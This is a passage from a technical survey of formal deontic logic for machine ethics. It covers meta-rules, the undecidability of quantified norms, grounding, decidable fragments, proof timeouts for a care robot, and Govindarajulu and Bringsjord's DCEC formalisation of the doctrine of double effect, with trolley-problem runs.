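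### Rules about rules

In GRACE, a person changes the rules. Olivieri, Governatori and colleagues (2022), in *Deontic Meta-Rules*, let other rules do it. A meta-rule can have a rule as its conclusion:

$$m:\; \mathit{outbreak} \Rightarrow (r_4:\; \mathit{fallen} \Rightarrow_O \mathit{tellDoctor})$$

During an outbreak, the home's norms include a duty to tell a doctor about falls. A meta-rule can also exclude a rule. Olivieri and colleagues cite the Italian constitution, which bars any norm that prescribes capital punishment.

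Rules can serve as conditions too. In one example, a company treats information as confidential if disclosing it would harm the company. A meta-rule can express this by taking as its condition that the rule from disclosure to harm is in force. The classical formula $\mathit{disclose} \to \mathit{harm}$ would not work as the condition, because it is true whenever nobody discloses the information, so all undisclosed information would count as confidential, even if it were harmless.

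Olivieri and colleagues allow only one level of nesting, so a meta-rule cannot contain another. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, $O(\Sigma^5)$, where $\Sigma$ counts the literals, rules and priorities in the theory. For a theory of size 1,000, this worst-case bound is on the order of $10^{15}$ steps, which would take more than 11 days at a billion steps per second. They do not cover meta-rules that change the priorities, which they leave to future work.

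### Which conflicts a fixed order can settle

A fixed priority relation works when one norm should override another in all circumstances. For example, a statute outranks a house rule, and an exception outranks the norm it was written for. If the right answer depends on circumstances, the designer can often split a rule, but only for circumstances that somebody foresaw. The home did this when it added a stronger rule for confused residents.

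Differences of degree are harder to encode. Privacy may outweigh a bruise but not a broken hip, so the designer has to choose where one rule stops and the next begins. Defeasible logic also doesn't combine the weight of separate reasons. Ada may be frail, alone and due for surgery tomorrow. Each of these may be too weak a reason to override her request, but together they might be strong enough. Since $r_2$ defeats any number of weaker rules, the designer would have to write a separate rule for the combination.

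Priorities between norms don't help when a norm conflicts with itself. Suppose Ada and Bert fall at the same moment in different rooms, and the robot can reach only one of them in time. The duty to go to Ada and the duty to go to Bert come from the same rule, and GRACE explicitly leaves different instances of a rule unranked. The home could give preference to whoever is more badly hurt, but the two may be equally hurt. In defeasible logic, if rules state that each duty counts against the other, the robot has no duty to go to either. The home wants the robot to have a duty to go to Ada or Bert, but a defeasible rule cannot have "or" in its conclusion.

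## Norms that quantify over people and things

A duty to go to Ada or Bert leaves the robot a choice, which neither a duty to go to Ada nor a duty to go to Bert would do. The care robot's original norm contains the same distinction, because it requires the robot to tell *some* nurse. Let $T(y)$ stand for "the robot tells nurse $y$ about Ada". First-order modal logic, which combines quantifiers with operators such as $O$, can state two different duties:

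$$O\,\exists y\,T(y) \qquad\qquad \exists y\,O\,T(y)$$

$O\,\exists y\,T(y)$ is true if the robot tells a nurse in every acceptable situation, though perhaps a different nurse in each. $\exists y\,O\,T(y)$ is true if there is a particular nurse whom the robot tells in all of them. The home wants $O\,\exists y\,T(y)$. Under the other formula, the robot might tell Ben and still fail in its duty, if it had to tell Ana.

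*Some Paradoxes, Easy and Hard* quotes a fourteenth-century version of the puzzle, a sophism by the philosopher John Buridan in which someone promises a good horse in return for a service. The promiser owes a horse but does not owe any particular horse, since any other good horse would also settle the debt.

Liu, Padmanabha and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bundles Good Deals for FOML?*, separate the two formulas with three tiny models. Adapted to nurses, and with a column for the propositional letter $s$, "a nurse is told", they look like this:

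| Acceptable situations | $O\,\exists y\,T(y)$ | $\exists y\,O\,T(y)$ | $O\,s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tells Ana in one, Ben in the other | true | false | true |
| Robot tells Ana in one, nobody in the other | false | false | false |
| Robot tells Ana in the only one | true | true | true |

In the top and bottom rows, $s$ is true in every acceptable situation, so no formula built from $s$ and $O$ is true in one row and false in the other. To keep the distinction in propositional logic, a designer needs a letter for each nurse, and can then write $O(a \lor b)$ for one duty and $O\,a \lor O\,b$ for the other.

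Rule languages can make the unwanted reading easier to write. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) assumes that designers write deontic formulas as Horn programs whose operators each apply to a single condition. A rule's variables are quantified outside its operators, so "obligatory: tell Y" concerns one particular Y. To require only that some nurse be told, the designer needs a separate predicate for "some nurse has heard", as in Wright's programs.

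### Why quantified norms are undecidable

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary first-order formula is valid. Turing's proof, as Stenseke recounts, used the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler explain why no program can solve it in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014). Suppose that a program $\mathcal{A}$ always answered correctly. We could then write a program $\mathcal{A}'$ that reads the text of any program and uses $\mathcal{A}$ to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. If the answer is yes, $\mathcal{A}'$ runs forever, and if it is no, $\mathcal{A}'$ stops. Given its own text, $\mathcal{A}'$ would stop if and only if it did not stop, so $\mathcal{A}$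 cannot exist.

Like Horn clauses with function symbols, first-order sentences can describe any program's run, so a decision procedure for entailment would solve the halting problem.

Rybakov and Shkatov (2017), in *Undecidability of first-order modal and intuitionistic logics with two variables*, recall that first-order logic is decidable if every predicate applies to one individual at a time, as "has fallen" does. Adding a single two-place predicate, such as "looks after", makes it undecidable.

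Saul Kripke showed in 1962 that with modal operators even one-place predicates lead to undecidability. The proof uses permissions to imitate a two-place predicate. Let $F(x)$ stand for "someone reports a fall by $x$", $H(y)$ for "$y$ receives a message" and $P$ for "it is permitted that". Now replace "$x$ looks after $y$" throughout a first-order sentence with

$$P\,(F(x) \land H(y))$$

For any pattern of who looks after whom, there is a model with one acceptable situation for each pair $(x, y)$ where $x$ looks after $y$. In that situation, $F$ is true only of $x$ and $H$ only of $y$. (If nobody looks after anybody, the model needs just one acceptable situation, where $F$ and $H$ are true of nobody.) The permission then holds for $x$ and $y$ exactly when $x$ looks after $y$. A procedure that decided the modal sentences would therefore decide all first-order sentences about "looks after",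 which is impossible.

Kripke's method uses no nested operators, so avoiding nested obligations does not make satisfiability decidable once the logic has quantifiers. In propositional deontic logic, the same restriction reduces satisfiability from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete.

Rybakov and Shkatov prove the stronger result that quantified D is undecidable even with two variables and a single one-place predicate. D is another name for standard deontic logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*. The proof starts from the tiling problem, the undecidable problem of whether copies of some given square tiles can cover an infinite grid so that all touching edges match. Earlier work had translated this problem into modal sentences with many one-place predicates. Rybakov and Shkatov replace these predicates with patterns of a single predicate $Q$. Roughly,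 the third of the original predicates applies to $x$ if there is a chain of worlds along which $Q(x)$ is true and then becomes false and true again exactly three times.

An obligation operator is itself a kind of quantifier. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) makes this explicit by defining obligation inside the situation calculus, a first-order language for actions and their effects:

$$\mathbf{Oblg}(\phi, s) \;\equiv\; \forall s'\,\big(O(s', s) \to \phi[s']\big)$$

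This is the truth condition from standard deontic logic, with the relation $O$ linking $s$ to its ideal situations. A norm about everyone then quantifies over both people and situations. According to *Decidability in First-Order Modal Logic with Non-Rigid Constants and Definite Descriptions* (Artale, Hampson and colleagues, 2025), the resulting two-dimensional structure is often rich enough to encode a Turing machine.

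### Grounding and its limits

Designers can avoid undecidability by grounding the norms over the constants that occur in them, as *System Predictor* (2023) describes for logic programs. In a logic with quantifiers, grounding turns "for every" into a long "and", and "there is" into a long "or". If Ana and Ben are the only nurses, the two duties become $O(a \lor b)$ and $O\,a \lor O\,b$, which remain distinct.

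The main problem is that the number of instances grows exponentially with the number of variables in a rule, as in Datalog. *Automated Hybrid Grounding Using Structural and Data-Driven Heuristics* (2025) gives a matching bound for answer set programs. If the home has 200 residents, staff and regular visitors in total, the three-place predicate "$x$ tells $y$ about $z$" produces $200^3$, or eight million, atoms, and a rule with four variables has 1.6 billion instances. A deontic model needs a separate copy of the eight million atoms for every acceptable situation.

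Most of these atoms are useless. If only the robot tells, only the 12 nurses listen and only the 40 residents fall, 480 remain. Grounding programs can also leave out unneeded instances automatically. The method in *Diminution* (2025) starts from the facts and creates an instance of a rule only when the rule's positive conditions match atoms that could be true. If only Ada has fallen and two nurses are on duty, a rule about fallen residents and nurses on duty has two instances instead of 40,000. *Diminution* also describes grounding over a chosen part of the domain. A home could ground one ward at a time this way, but it would lose the instances that connect a nurse on one ward with a resident on another.

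Grounding preserves what follows from a norm if the list of names is complete, each individual has one name, and the same individuals exist in every acceptable situation. A locked care home at night comes close to meeting these conditions. Where they fail, grounding can change what the norm means. Suppose the robot learns that somebody has fallen in the garden. Grounding this over the 40 residents gives "Ada has fallen, or Bert has fallen, or ...". If 39 residents are in bed, the grounded statement implies that the 40th is lying in the garden, but the person there may be a visitor who isn't on the list.

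The grounded norm also omits a resident who moves in at noon until somebody adds the resident's name and grounds the norms again. Adding a name is easy when people arrive through the front office. But the rules themselves may generate an endless series, such as the minutes after a fall, which nobody can list in full. *On the Foundations of Grounding in Answer Set Programming* (2021) notes that a solver needs a finite set of instances.

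Finally, "everyone" in a grounded norm covers only the people the norm was grounded over. Suppose a norm requires a separate nurse at the bedside of every resident who falls, and two nurses are on duty. With two residents, the norm can always be kept. With three, it cannot be kept if all of them fall at once. Checking the norm against the current list of two would not reveal this, but a first-order proof can cover homes of every size. A manufacturer that sells the same robot to hundreds of homes needs such a proof. Checking last night's log does not require one, because the people involved are already fixed.

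### Decidable fragments

Some fragments let a designer quantify over unnamed individuals and remain decidable. They exclude different moral sentences:

| Fragment | Sentence that fits | Sentence that does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded | Whoever promises someone something keeps the promise. | Everyone respects everyone. |
| Two-variable | Everyone respects everyone. | Whoever delegates to someone who delegates to another answers for that other person. |
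| Monodic | Every adult citizen must pay tax. | Whoever promises someone something must keep the promise. |
| Loosely bundled | Whoever promises someone something must keep the promise. | Every resident has somebody who must look after them. |

The sentences for the guarded and two-variable fragments describe good conduct without a "must", because these are fragments of ordinary first-order logic.

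In the guarded fragment, each quantifier comes with an atom, its guard, that contains all the variables in use:

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\big(\mathit{Promised}(x,y) \to \mathit{Kept}(x,y)\big)$$

"Everyone respects everyone" has no such guard, because it applies to pairs of people who have nothing to do with each other. Rewording it doesn't help, because a guarded sentence without names cannot distinguish a home from two unconnected copies of it. If "everyone respects everyone" is true of the home, it is false of the two copies together, since nobody respects the people in the other copy. The fragment therefore suits duties that arise from a relationship, such as a promise or a nurse's care for a patient, better than duties owed to strangers.

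The two-variable fragment does not require guards, but it allows only two variables, which a sentence may reuse. The delegation sentence needs a third, because if it reused $x$ for the last person, it could no longer refer to the person who delegated first. Artale and colleagues also consider an extension with counting, which can express "no nurse looks after more than four residents". This extension is still decidable, but adding counting to the guarded fragment makes that fragment undecidable.

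The first-order version of the care robot's norm describes a ward where the robot has told a nurse about every fall. It fits the two-variable fragment because it uses two variables, and the guarded fragment because $\mathit{Told}(y,x)$ can serve as the guard for the nurse. But in *A Decidable Bundled Fragment of First-Order Modal Logic Without Finite Model Property*, Joshi and Padmanabha (2025) report that almost all decidable fragments of first-order logic, including these two, become undecidable when modal operators are added.

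For the guarded fragment, the standard translation of modal formulas shows what goes wrong. Benzmüller and colleagues point out that propositional modal formulas translate into guarded ones, with the relation $R$ between worlds as the guard. With people added, $O\,\exists y\,\mathit{Told}(y,x)$ becomes

$$\forall v\,\big(R(w,v) \to \exists y\,\mathit{Told}(y,x,v)\big)$$

and the guard $R(w,v)$ does not contain $x$.

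The monodic fragment, which logicians identified in the early 2000s, allows at most one free variable inside an operator. Joshi and Padmanabha's example of a tax duty satisfies this condition:

$$\forall x\,\big((\mathit{Citizen}(x) \land \mathit{Adult}(x)) \to O\,\mathit{PayTax}(x)\big)$$

A duty with one free variable, such as "$x$ must pay tax", behaves like a one-place predicate, so Kripke's method, which needs two free variables inside the operator, does not apply. Reasoning is usually decidable if the rest of the sentence also stays within a decidable fragment, such as the guarded fragment. But a duty to keep a promise has the form $O\,\mathit{Kept}(x,y)$, with two free variables. A designer can treat the promise as an individual $p$ and write $O\,\mathit{Kept}(p)$, but then cannot require that the promise have the same maker in every acceptable situation, because that would again take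 two free variables inside an operator.

Liu and colleagues allow loosely bundled formulas to have any number of variables inside an operator, but within one world "there is" may not come after "for every". The duty to keep promises satisfies this rule because it begins with two "for every" quantifiers. "Every resident has somebody who must look after them" breaks it, because it has the form $\forall x\,\exists y\,O\,\mathit{LooksAfter}(y,x)$.

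The care robot's norm can take either of two forms:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\forall x\,\big(\mathit{Fallen}(x) \to O\,\exists y\,(\mathit{Nurse}(y) \land \mathit{Told}(y,x))\big)\\
&\forall x\,\big(\mathit{Fallen}(x) \to \exists y\,(\mathit{Nurse}(y) \land O\,\mathit{Told}(y,x))\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The version with $O\,\exists y$ is the more sensible norm and the one the home wants. In this case it is also easier to reason about than the version with $\exists y$ outside the operator, because it is both monodic and loosely bundled, while the other is neither.

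The loosely bundled fragment is decidable only if acceptable situations may contain people who do not exist in the actual one. If every situation must contain exactly the same people, even a smaller bundled fragment with only one-place predicates is undecidable. Requiring the same people everywhere does not make the population finite or supply a list of names, so it gives none of the benefits of grounding. Decidability also depends on the choice of modal logic. *Bundled fragments of first-order modal logic* (2018) reports that a bundled fragment is undecidable over S5 models, the standard models of knowledge.

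Joshi and Padmanabha proved that another bundled fragment is decidable even though some of its formulas are satisfiable only with infinitely many individuals. One such requirement is that everyone answers to somebody, nobody answers to themselves, and whoever answers to a person also answers to everyone that person answers to. These norms are logically consistent, but no care home could satisfy them, because a finite chain of command must end with someone who answers to nobody. Grounding the norms over the staff list would reveal the problem.

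Norms also refer to people by role. If the robot must tell the nurse in charge, and Ana is in charge tonight, it doesn't follow that the robot must tell Ana, because somebody else may be in charge in an acceptable situation. Such descriptions were known to make several monodic logics undecidable. Artale and colleagues prove that in the basic modal logic K, validity remains decidable for the monodic versions of the guarded and two-variable fragments. This carries over to standard deontic logic, where a program only has to add premises that each world has an acceptable one, down to the depth of nesting in the formula. But the problem is undecidable if general rules must hold in every world of K and the same people exist in all of them.

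Decidable logics can still be slow to reason with. Validity in the guarded fragment is complete for doubly exponential time, which allows running times such as $2^{2^n}$, a number with 309 digits when $n = 10$. For loosely bundled formulas, the known procedure needs exponential memory. These are worst cases, but *Efficient First-Order Temporal Logic for Infinite-State Systems* reports that even with one-place predicates, the complexity of monodic temporal logic makes it difficult to use for larger applications.

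### Proving a prohibition and failing to prove one

Suppose Ada has locked her door, and a robot that hears a thud behind it has to work out whether it may open the door. Entailment is only semi-decidable here too, so a proof search will eventually find any prohibition that follows from the home's norms, but may never end if none does. No other method can confirm every case in which a prohibition does not follow. If one could, a program could run it alongside the proof search, and one of the two would always stop, which would make the logic decidable.

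For some logics, a program can decide whether a formula is provable by running two procedures. One lists everything provable while the other tests the formula against finite models, and one of them always gives an answer. Stenseke describes this method for propositional dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about programs. In quantified deontic logic, some underivable prohibitions have only infinite countermodels, so a search through finite models can miss them, as it did with temporal STIT logic.

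The rule "permitted unless provably forbidden", which amounts to weak permission, therefore has no complete procedure. In defeasible logic, the search for a proof always ends, so a program could record a failure and reason from it. With unrestricted quantifiers, the search may never end, so the robot may never establish that no proof exists.

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) build this kind of condition into a test for machines. The doctrine allows some acts with both good and bad effects, provided the agent does not intend the harm or use it as a means, and the good clearly outweighs the harm. Their version, written in a quantified modal logic, also requires that the act not be forbidden, and expresses this as the absence of a proof. The printed formula contains an extra negation, so taken literally it would accept an act that consistent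 norms prove forbidden and reject one they prove not to be forbidden.

With the negation removed, the condition matches Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's description of it, but a search cannot always confirm it. Nor can a search always confirm their condition that the agent intends no bad effect, since both conditions require that something has no proof. By contrast, their condition that the benefit exceeds a threshold requires a proof. Because the doctrine includes both kinds of condition, in general no search can confirm every act that complies with it or every act that violates it. Even so, they successfully simulated scenarios from experiments on human moral judgment.

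This success is compatible with undecidability. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) explains, for a related theorem, that undecidability rules out a single procedure that works in every case, but a program may still settle any particular case. Benzmüller and colleagues found that undecidability often does not hinder experiments with ethical theories, although the robot outside Ada's door cannot wait as long for an answer as an experimenter can.

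A designer could reverse the default and allow only acts that are provably permitted. This replaces weak permission with strong permission, which needs an explicit norm. The robot can then act as soon as it finds a proof. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) uses a consistency requirement to ensure that strong permission implies weak permission. So if the norms are consistent, a proof that the robot may open the door also guarantees that no prohibition follows. But the norms are consistent only if no contradiction can be proved from them, and no search can confirm the absence of a proof in every case. The robot would also be unable to do anything that nobody had thought to permit.

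### When the search runs out of time

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system should have a built-in constraint that guarantees it always stops after finitely many steps. A clock is enough to guarantee this for the robot at the door, but it does not determine whether the robot should act, refrain or ask somebody when the time is up.

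If the robot acts when its search runs out of time, it may violate a prohibition that a longer search would have found. Under this policy, adding norms may slow the search and so lead the robot to commit more forbidden acts. If it refrains instead, added norms make it more passive, even though Ada may be lying on the floor. Refraining may also violate a norm, because the home may oblige the robot to check on a resident after a thud, and the search for that obligation can run out of time too.

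Englert and colleagues describe a case in which an engineer suspected of sabotage delivers the control software for a railway switch. A robot must detain her if the software could ever send a train towards workers on a closed track, and must otherwise eventually release her. The robot has the complete source code, and the engineer has promised that the software always finishes quickly. The robot can test one input after another, and if the software is malicious, it will eventually find an input that proves it. If the software is safe, the testing may never end, and no other algorithm can settle all such cases. A robot that holds the engineer until it has proved her innocent may hold an innocent person forever, while one that releases her after a fixed time will release some saboteurs. Englert and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a human guard could do better.

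Asking a person takes time and attention. If the robot makes 300 checks a night and 2% time out, it will interrupt the staff six times, perhaps during the medication round, and somebody has to answer before the deadline. A nurse with the authority to do so can *decide* whether the robot may open the door, even if the nurse is no better than the robot at working out what follows from the norms. If the home records the decision as an explicit permission or prohibition, later searches can find it immediately.

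The choice between acting and refraining depends on the possible harms. Let $p$ be the probability that the act is forbidden, given that the search has timed out, $C_w$ the cost of wrongly acting and $C_m$ the cost of wrongly refraining. Acting has the lower expected cost if

$$p\,C_w < (1-p)\,C_m$$

If leaving Ada on the floor is fifty times as bad as intruding on her privacy, the robot should open the door unless $p$ exceeds about 98%. If wrongly giving her a sedative is fifty times as bad as wrongly withholding it, the robot should give it only if $p$ is below about 2%. Asking is better than acting or not acting if the answer arrives in time and asking does less harm than either is expected to do.

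Nobody knows $p$ precisely, because whether a search times out depends on the prover as well as the norms. Almost any estimate leads to the same choice for the locked door. But for the sedative, the home would need good evidence that $p$ is very small, so the safer default is to withhold it and call a nurse.

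## Belief, knowledge and intention inside a norm

The care robot's norm depends on what the robot knows, but other norms, such as the doctrine of double effect, depend on what an agent intends. Researchers have formalised this doctrine in logics ranging from a quantified modal logic to propositional rules, so it is a good test of how much expressive power such norms need.

The usual examples of the doctrine of double effect are two trolley problems. A runaway trolley is heading for several people on a track. In Switch, the agent can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the agent can stop it only by pushing a bystander in front of it. Most people accept switching and reject pushing, although each act kills one person and saves the others. The doctrine gives the same verdicts, because the death is a side effect in Switch and the means of rescue in Push.

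### Why "knows" is not an ordinary predicate

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord show that treating "knows" as an ordinary first-order predicate to avoid modal logic can produce a contradiction from harmless premises. In their example, an agent $a$ knows that the killer is whoever owns the knife, and Moe owns the knife, but $a$ does not know that Moe is the killer.

$$
\begin{aligned}
1.\;& K(a, \mathit{Killer}(\mathit{owner}(\mathit{knife}))) && \text{given}\\
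2.\;& \neg K(a, \mathit{Killer}(\mathit{Moe})) && \text{given}\\
3.\;& \mathit{Moe} = \mathit{owner}(\mathit{knife}) && \text{given}\\
4.\;& K(a, \mathit{Killer}(\mathit{Moe})) && \text{from 1 and 3}\\
5.\;& \bot && \text{from 2 and 4}
\end{aligned}
$$

Line 4 follows because first-order logic lets a program swap equal terms anywhere. The care robot could easily be in the same position, knowing that the resident of room 12 has fallen but not that Ada has, because nobody has told it that Ada lives there. If "knows" were an ordinary predicate, this gap would make the robot's knowledge base inconsistent, and every act would become obligatory. Logicians call "knows that" an intensional operator because equal terms cannot always be swapped inside it. The RAIR Lab, where Govindarajulu and Bringsjord developed their logic, describes the same failure for a "belief" property that changes over time.

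Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that several stronger first-order encodings fail too. The standard translation of modal logic avoids this proof because it gives each term an extra argument for the world, so line 3 concerns only the actual world and line 4 does not follow. The proof also doesn't affect propositional rules, since they contain no terms to swap. A program can have one letter for "the robot knows that the resident of room 12 has fallen" and another for "the robot knows that Ada has fallen", but the programmer then has to write the rule that connects them once the robot learns where Ada lives.

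### The deontic cognitive event calculus

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord formalise double effect in the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC). Its first-order core, the event calculus, describes how events change fluents, which are properties whose truth can change over time. $\mathit{Holds}(f,t)$ means fluent $f$ is true at time $t$, and $\mathit{happens}(e,t)$ means event $e$ occurs at $t$. Every term has a type, such as agent, action or moment.

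The calculus adds operators for knowledge ($K$), belief ($B$), desire ($D$), intention ($I$), perception, communication and common knowledge. Most of them name an agent and a time, and they can be nested:

$$B(\mathit{ana}, t, K(\mathit{robot}, t, \mathit{Holds}(\mathit{fallen}(\mathit{ada}), t)))$$

This means that Ana believes at $t$ that the robot knows that Ada has fallen. The obligation $O(a,t,\phi,\chi)$ means that at $t$, agent $a$ ought to make $\chi$ true if $\phi$ holds.

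DCEC defines these operators by rules of inference instead of possible worlds. An agent knows whatever it can prove from what it knows, and what it knows is true. Another rule turns obligations into intentions:

$$\frac{B(a,t,\phi) \qquad B(a,t,O(a,t,\phi,\chi)) \qquad O(a,t,\phi,\chi)}{K(a,t,I(a,t,\chi))}$$

If an agent has an obligation in situation $\phi$, believes that it has this obligation, and believes that $\phi$ is the case, then it intends to fulfil the obligation and knows that it intends to. This assumption is reasonable for a well-built robot, but not for people.

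The printed rules close knowledge and belief under proof, but not intention. This matters because *Hyperintensional Intention (2025)* objects that logics of intention often make agents intend the foreseen side effects of their actions. If intention were closed under known consequences, an agent that intended to divert the trolley would also intend the death on the side track, and Switch would be as bad as Push. *Hyperintensional Intention* argues that even closure under logical equivalence is too strong, and gives a complete set of axioms for a logic without that closure.

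### Double effect in DCEC

An act complies with the doctrine in DCEC if it meets these conditions, where $\Gamma$ is everything the system has been told about the world and the agents:

| Clause | Condition | What a program must establish |
|---|---|---|
| $F_1$ | The act is not forbidden | $\Gamma$ proves no prohibition |
| $F_2$ | The net benefit exceeds a threshold $\gamma$ | $\Gamma$ proves it |
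| $F_{3a}$ | The agent intends at least one good effect | $\Gamma$ proves it |
| $F_{3b}$ | The agent intends no bad effect | $\Gamma$ proves no such intention |
| $F_4$ | No bad effect is a means to a good one | $\Gamma$ proves it |

The extra negation already mentioned is the first $\neg$ in the printed version of $F_1$:

$$\Gamma \not\vdash \neg O(a,t,\sigma,\neg \mathit{happens}(\mathit{action}(a,\alpha),t))$$

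Here $\sigma$ is the situation and $\alpha$ is the act. The same sign appears in their list of what a system must disclose before anyone can verify it. The list puts $\neg O(a,t,\sigma,\neg\phi)$ under the heading "Prohibitions", although the formula expresses a permission.

For $F_2$, a utility function $\mu$ gives each fluent a value at each moment up to a horizon $H$. If $\alpha_I$ contains the fluents that the act makes true and $\alpha_T$ those it makes false, the condition is

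$$\Gamma \vdash \sum_{y=t+1}^{H}\Big(\sum_{f\in\alpha_I}\mu(f,y)-\sum_{f\in\alpha_T}\mu(f,y)\Big) > \gamma$$

$F_4$ needs a definition of "means". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's idea is to remove the individuals involved in the bad effect and see whether the good effect still occurs. Let $\otimes(\Gamma,f)$ be the formulas in $\Gamma$ that mention none of the individuals named in $f$. Then $f$ is a means to a later effect $g$ if both occur given $\Gamma$, but

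$$\otimes(\Gamma,f) \vdash \neg\mathit{Holds}(g,t_2)$$

The printed definition has $\Gamma - \otimes(\Gamma,f)$ here, which keeps exactly the formulas that should go. Their explanation and examples fit the version above.

In Push, removing every formula about the bystander also removes the push, so the trolley continues and kills the others. The bystander's death therefore counts as a means. In Switch, the trolley still turns onto the side track even when nobody is standing there, so the death counts as a side effect.

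The test can give the wrong result when the good and bad effects involve the same individual, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge. Suppose Ada is hurt and has asked for privacy. If the robot tells Ana, Ada will be embarrassed but will get treatment. Her embarrassment does not help bring about the treatment. But if all formulas about Ada are removed, nobody gets treated, so the test classifies her embarrassment as a means and the doctrine forbids the report. Most medical treatment with side effects would fail the test for the same reason.

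The simple definition of $\otimes$ also assumes that nothing has two names, but the proof about Moe depends on his having two, "Moe" and "the owner of the knife". When something can have two names, the program needs a slower version of the test that also removes any formula containing a term provably equal to a deleted name.

### ShadowProver

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reason in DCEC with a theorem prover called ShadowProver. Representing modal operators as predicates would be fast but inconsistent, while encoding all of DCEC's proof rules in first-order logic would be accurate but slow. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, describe a third method for a small fragment with belief, obligation and goals:

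1. Replace each modal formula in the premises and the goal with a propositional letter, its "shadow". Identical formulas get the same letter.
2. Give the result to an ordinary first-order prover, SNARK. If it finds a proof, stop.
3. Otherwise, go back to the original premises, apply the modal rules to them and reason forward inside each belief. Add whatever follows.
4. If nothing new has followed, report failure. If something has, return to step 1.

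In the example about Moe, lines 1 and 2 become $p$ and $\neg q$. SNARK can use the equation in line 3, but the names inside $p$ and $q$ are hidden, so it cannot substitute one for the other and finds no contradiction. If $a$ later learns that Moe owns the knife, reasoning inside $a$'s knowledge correctly yields that Moe is the killer.

Govindarajulu and colleagues leave it to future work to prove that the method is sound and complete. Completeness matters for safety because $F_1$ and $F_{3b}$ each require that a particular formula has no proof, and no search can always confirm this. An incomplete prover may also stop and report failure even though a proof exists. It would then miss a prohibition or a bad intention and approve an act that the doctrine forbids.

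The fragment also cannot express an agent's beliefs about itself as itself. Govindarajulu and colleagues need such beliefs for a version of the doctrine that lets an agent use harm as a means if it knows that the harm affects only itself. A robot that cushions Ada's fall might know that unit 7 will be damaged without knowing that it is unit 7.

In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) still rely on ShadowProver to settle conflicting reports from several artificial agents.

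### Two trolley runs

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the definition on Switch and Push, with two people on the main track. Each death had a utility of $-1$ and the threshold $\gamma$ was 0.5, so the net benefit of sacrificing one person to save two was large enough.

| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in $\Gamma$ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the act | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the act | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
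| Check of $F_4$ | 0.49 s, satisfied | 0.055 s, violated |

Checking $F_1$, $F_{3a}$ and $F_{3b}$ took 0.57 seconds for both scenarios together. The program permitted switching and rejected pushing.

The runs show that a computer can apply the definition to a small case and get the expected answers. They give little evidence of how the time grows, because they cover only two scenarios of almost the same size, taken from a study by Hauser and colleagues that used 19 trolley problems. The runs also could not have exposed the extra negation in $F_1$. The only norm described in $\Gamma$ is the duty to save the two people. Neither a prohibition on pushing nor its negation follows from that duty, so both versions of the clause are satisfied.

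The intention operator also contributed little to the verdicts. The agent's intention to save the two people came from an obligation that the designers had written into $\Gamma$, and nothing implied an intention to kill anyone. $F_{3a}$ requires a step from intending that neither person dies to intending that the first does not. The printed rules don't allow that step, so the implementation must have used something beyond them. Both acts satisfied $F_1$ to $F_{3b}$, so the different verdicts came entirely from $F_4$, which contains no operator for belief or intention.

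Another of their examples does need intentions. Two self-driving cars have the same utility function and the same actions, and each must hit either a person or a dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Both hit the dog, but only the car without that intention complies with the doctrine. An observer who knows only the utilities and the behaviour cannot tell the cars apart.

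### The counterfactual clause

The full doctrine has a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in a situation that requires the act. The 2017 formalisation leaves it out. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2018), in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, split it into a desire for the situation to be different and a belief that in a different situation the agent would not act this way. The belief is a counterfactual, "if $\phi$ were the case, $\psi$ would be", which they write $\phi \hookrightarrow \psi$. Unless $\phi$ is itself contradictory, it follows from $\Gamma$ if

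$$\text{some } \Gamma' \subseteq \Gamma \text{ is consistent with } \phi, \text{ and } \Gamma' \cup \{\phi\} \vdash \psi$$

The program drops enough premises to make the rest consistent with $\phi$ and then looks for a proof of $\psi$. In the worst case it tries every subset, which means 32,768 for 15 premises and about 550 billion for the 39 in Switch. Since no program can always establish consistency, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord treat a set as consistent if the prover finds no contradiction within a time limit. If the limit is too short, the program may accept false counterfactuals.

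For the trolley dilemmas, deriving the desire took about 0.78 seconds and deriving the belief took 8.378 seconds. On 16 small problems with 2 to 15 premises, proving a counterfactual took 2.5 seconds on average and at most 11 seconds. Rejecting an absurd counterfactual took 19.7 seconds on average and up to two minutes.

Even with unlimited time, the definition lets the program prove too many counterfactuals. One of the 16 problems has the premises that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human. If the program keeps the first premise, it can prove that if Socrates were not mortal, he would not be human. But it can also keep only the second, which is consistent with his not being mortal, and prove that he would be human. A robot could likewise come to believe both that it would act differently in a better situation and that it would not. The definition needs some ranking of which premises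 to give up first.

### Tracing causes with answer sets

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, formalise the doctrine as an answer set program without modal operators. One part of the program describes events, their preconditions and their effects without moral terms. A separate part marks an event as undesirable if it ends something a person has a right to, such as being alive, and then applies the doctrine.

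The program traces chains of causes from an act to its consequences. It also derives what an event prevents. Roughly, event $E_1$ prevents $E_2$ if $E_1$ removes a condition that $E_2$ needed, the other conditions were in place, and $E_2$ did not happen. Without its time arguments, the rule that forbids pushing is

```
impermissible(A) :- occurs(A), consequence(A,E1), prevents(E1,E2),
                    undesirable(E1), undesirable(E2).
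```

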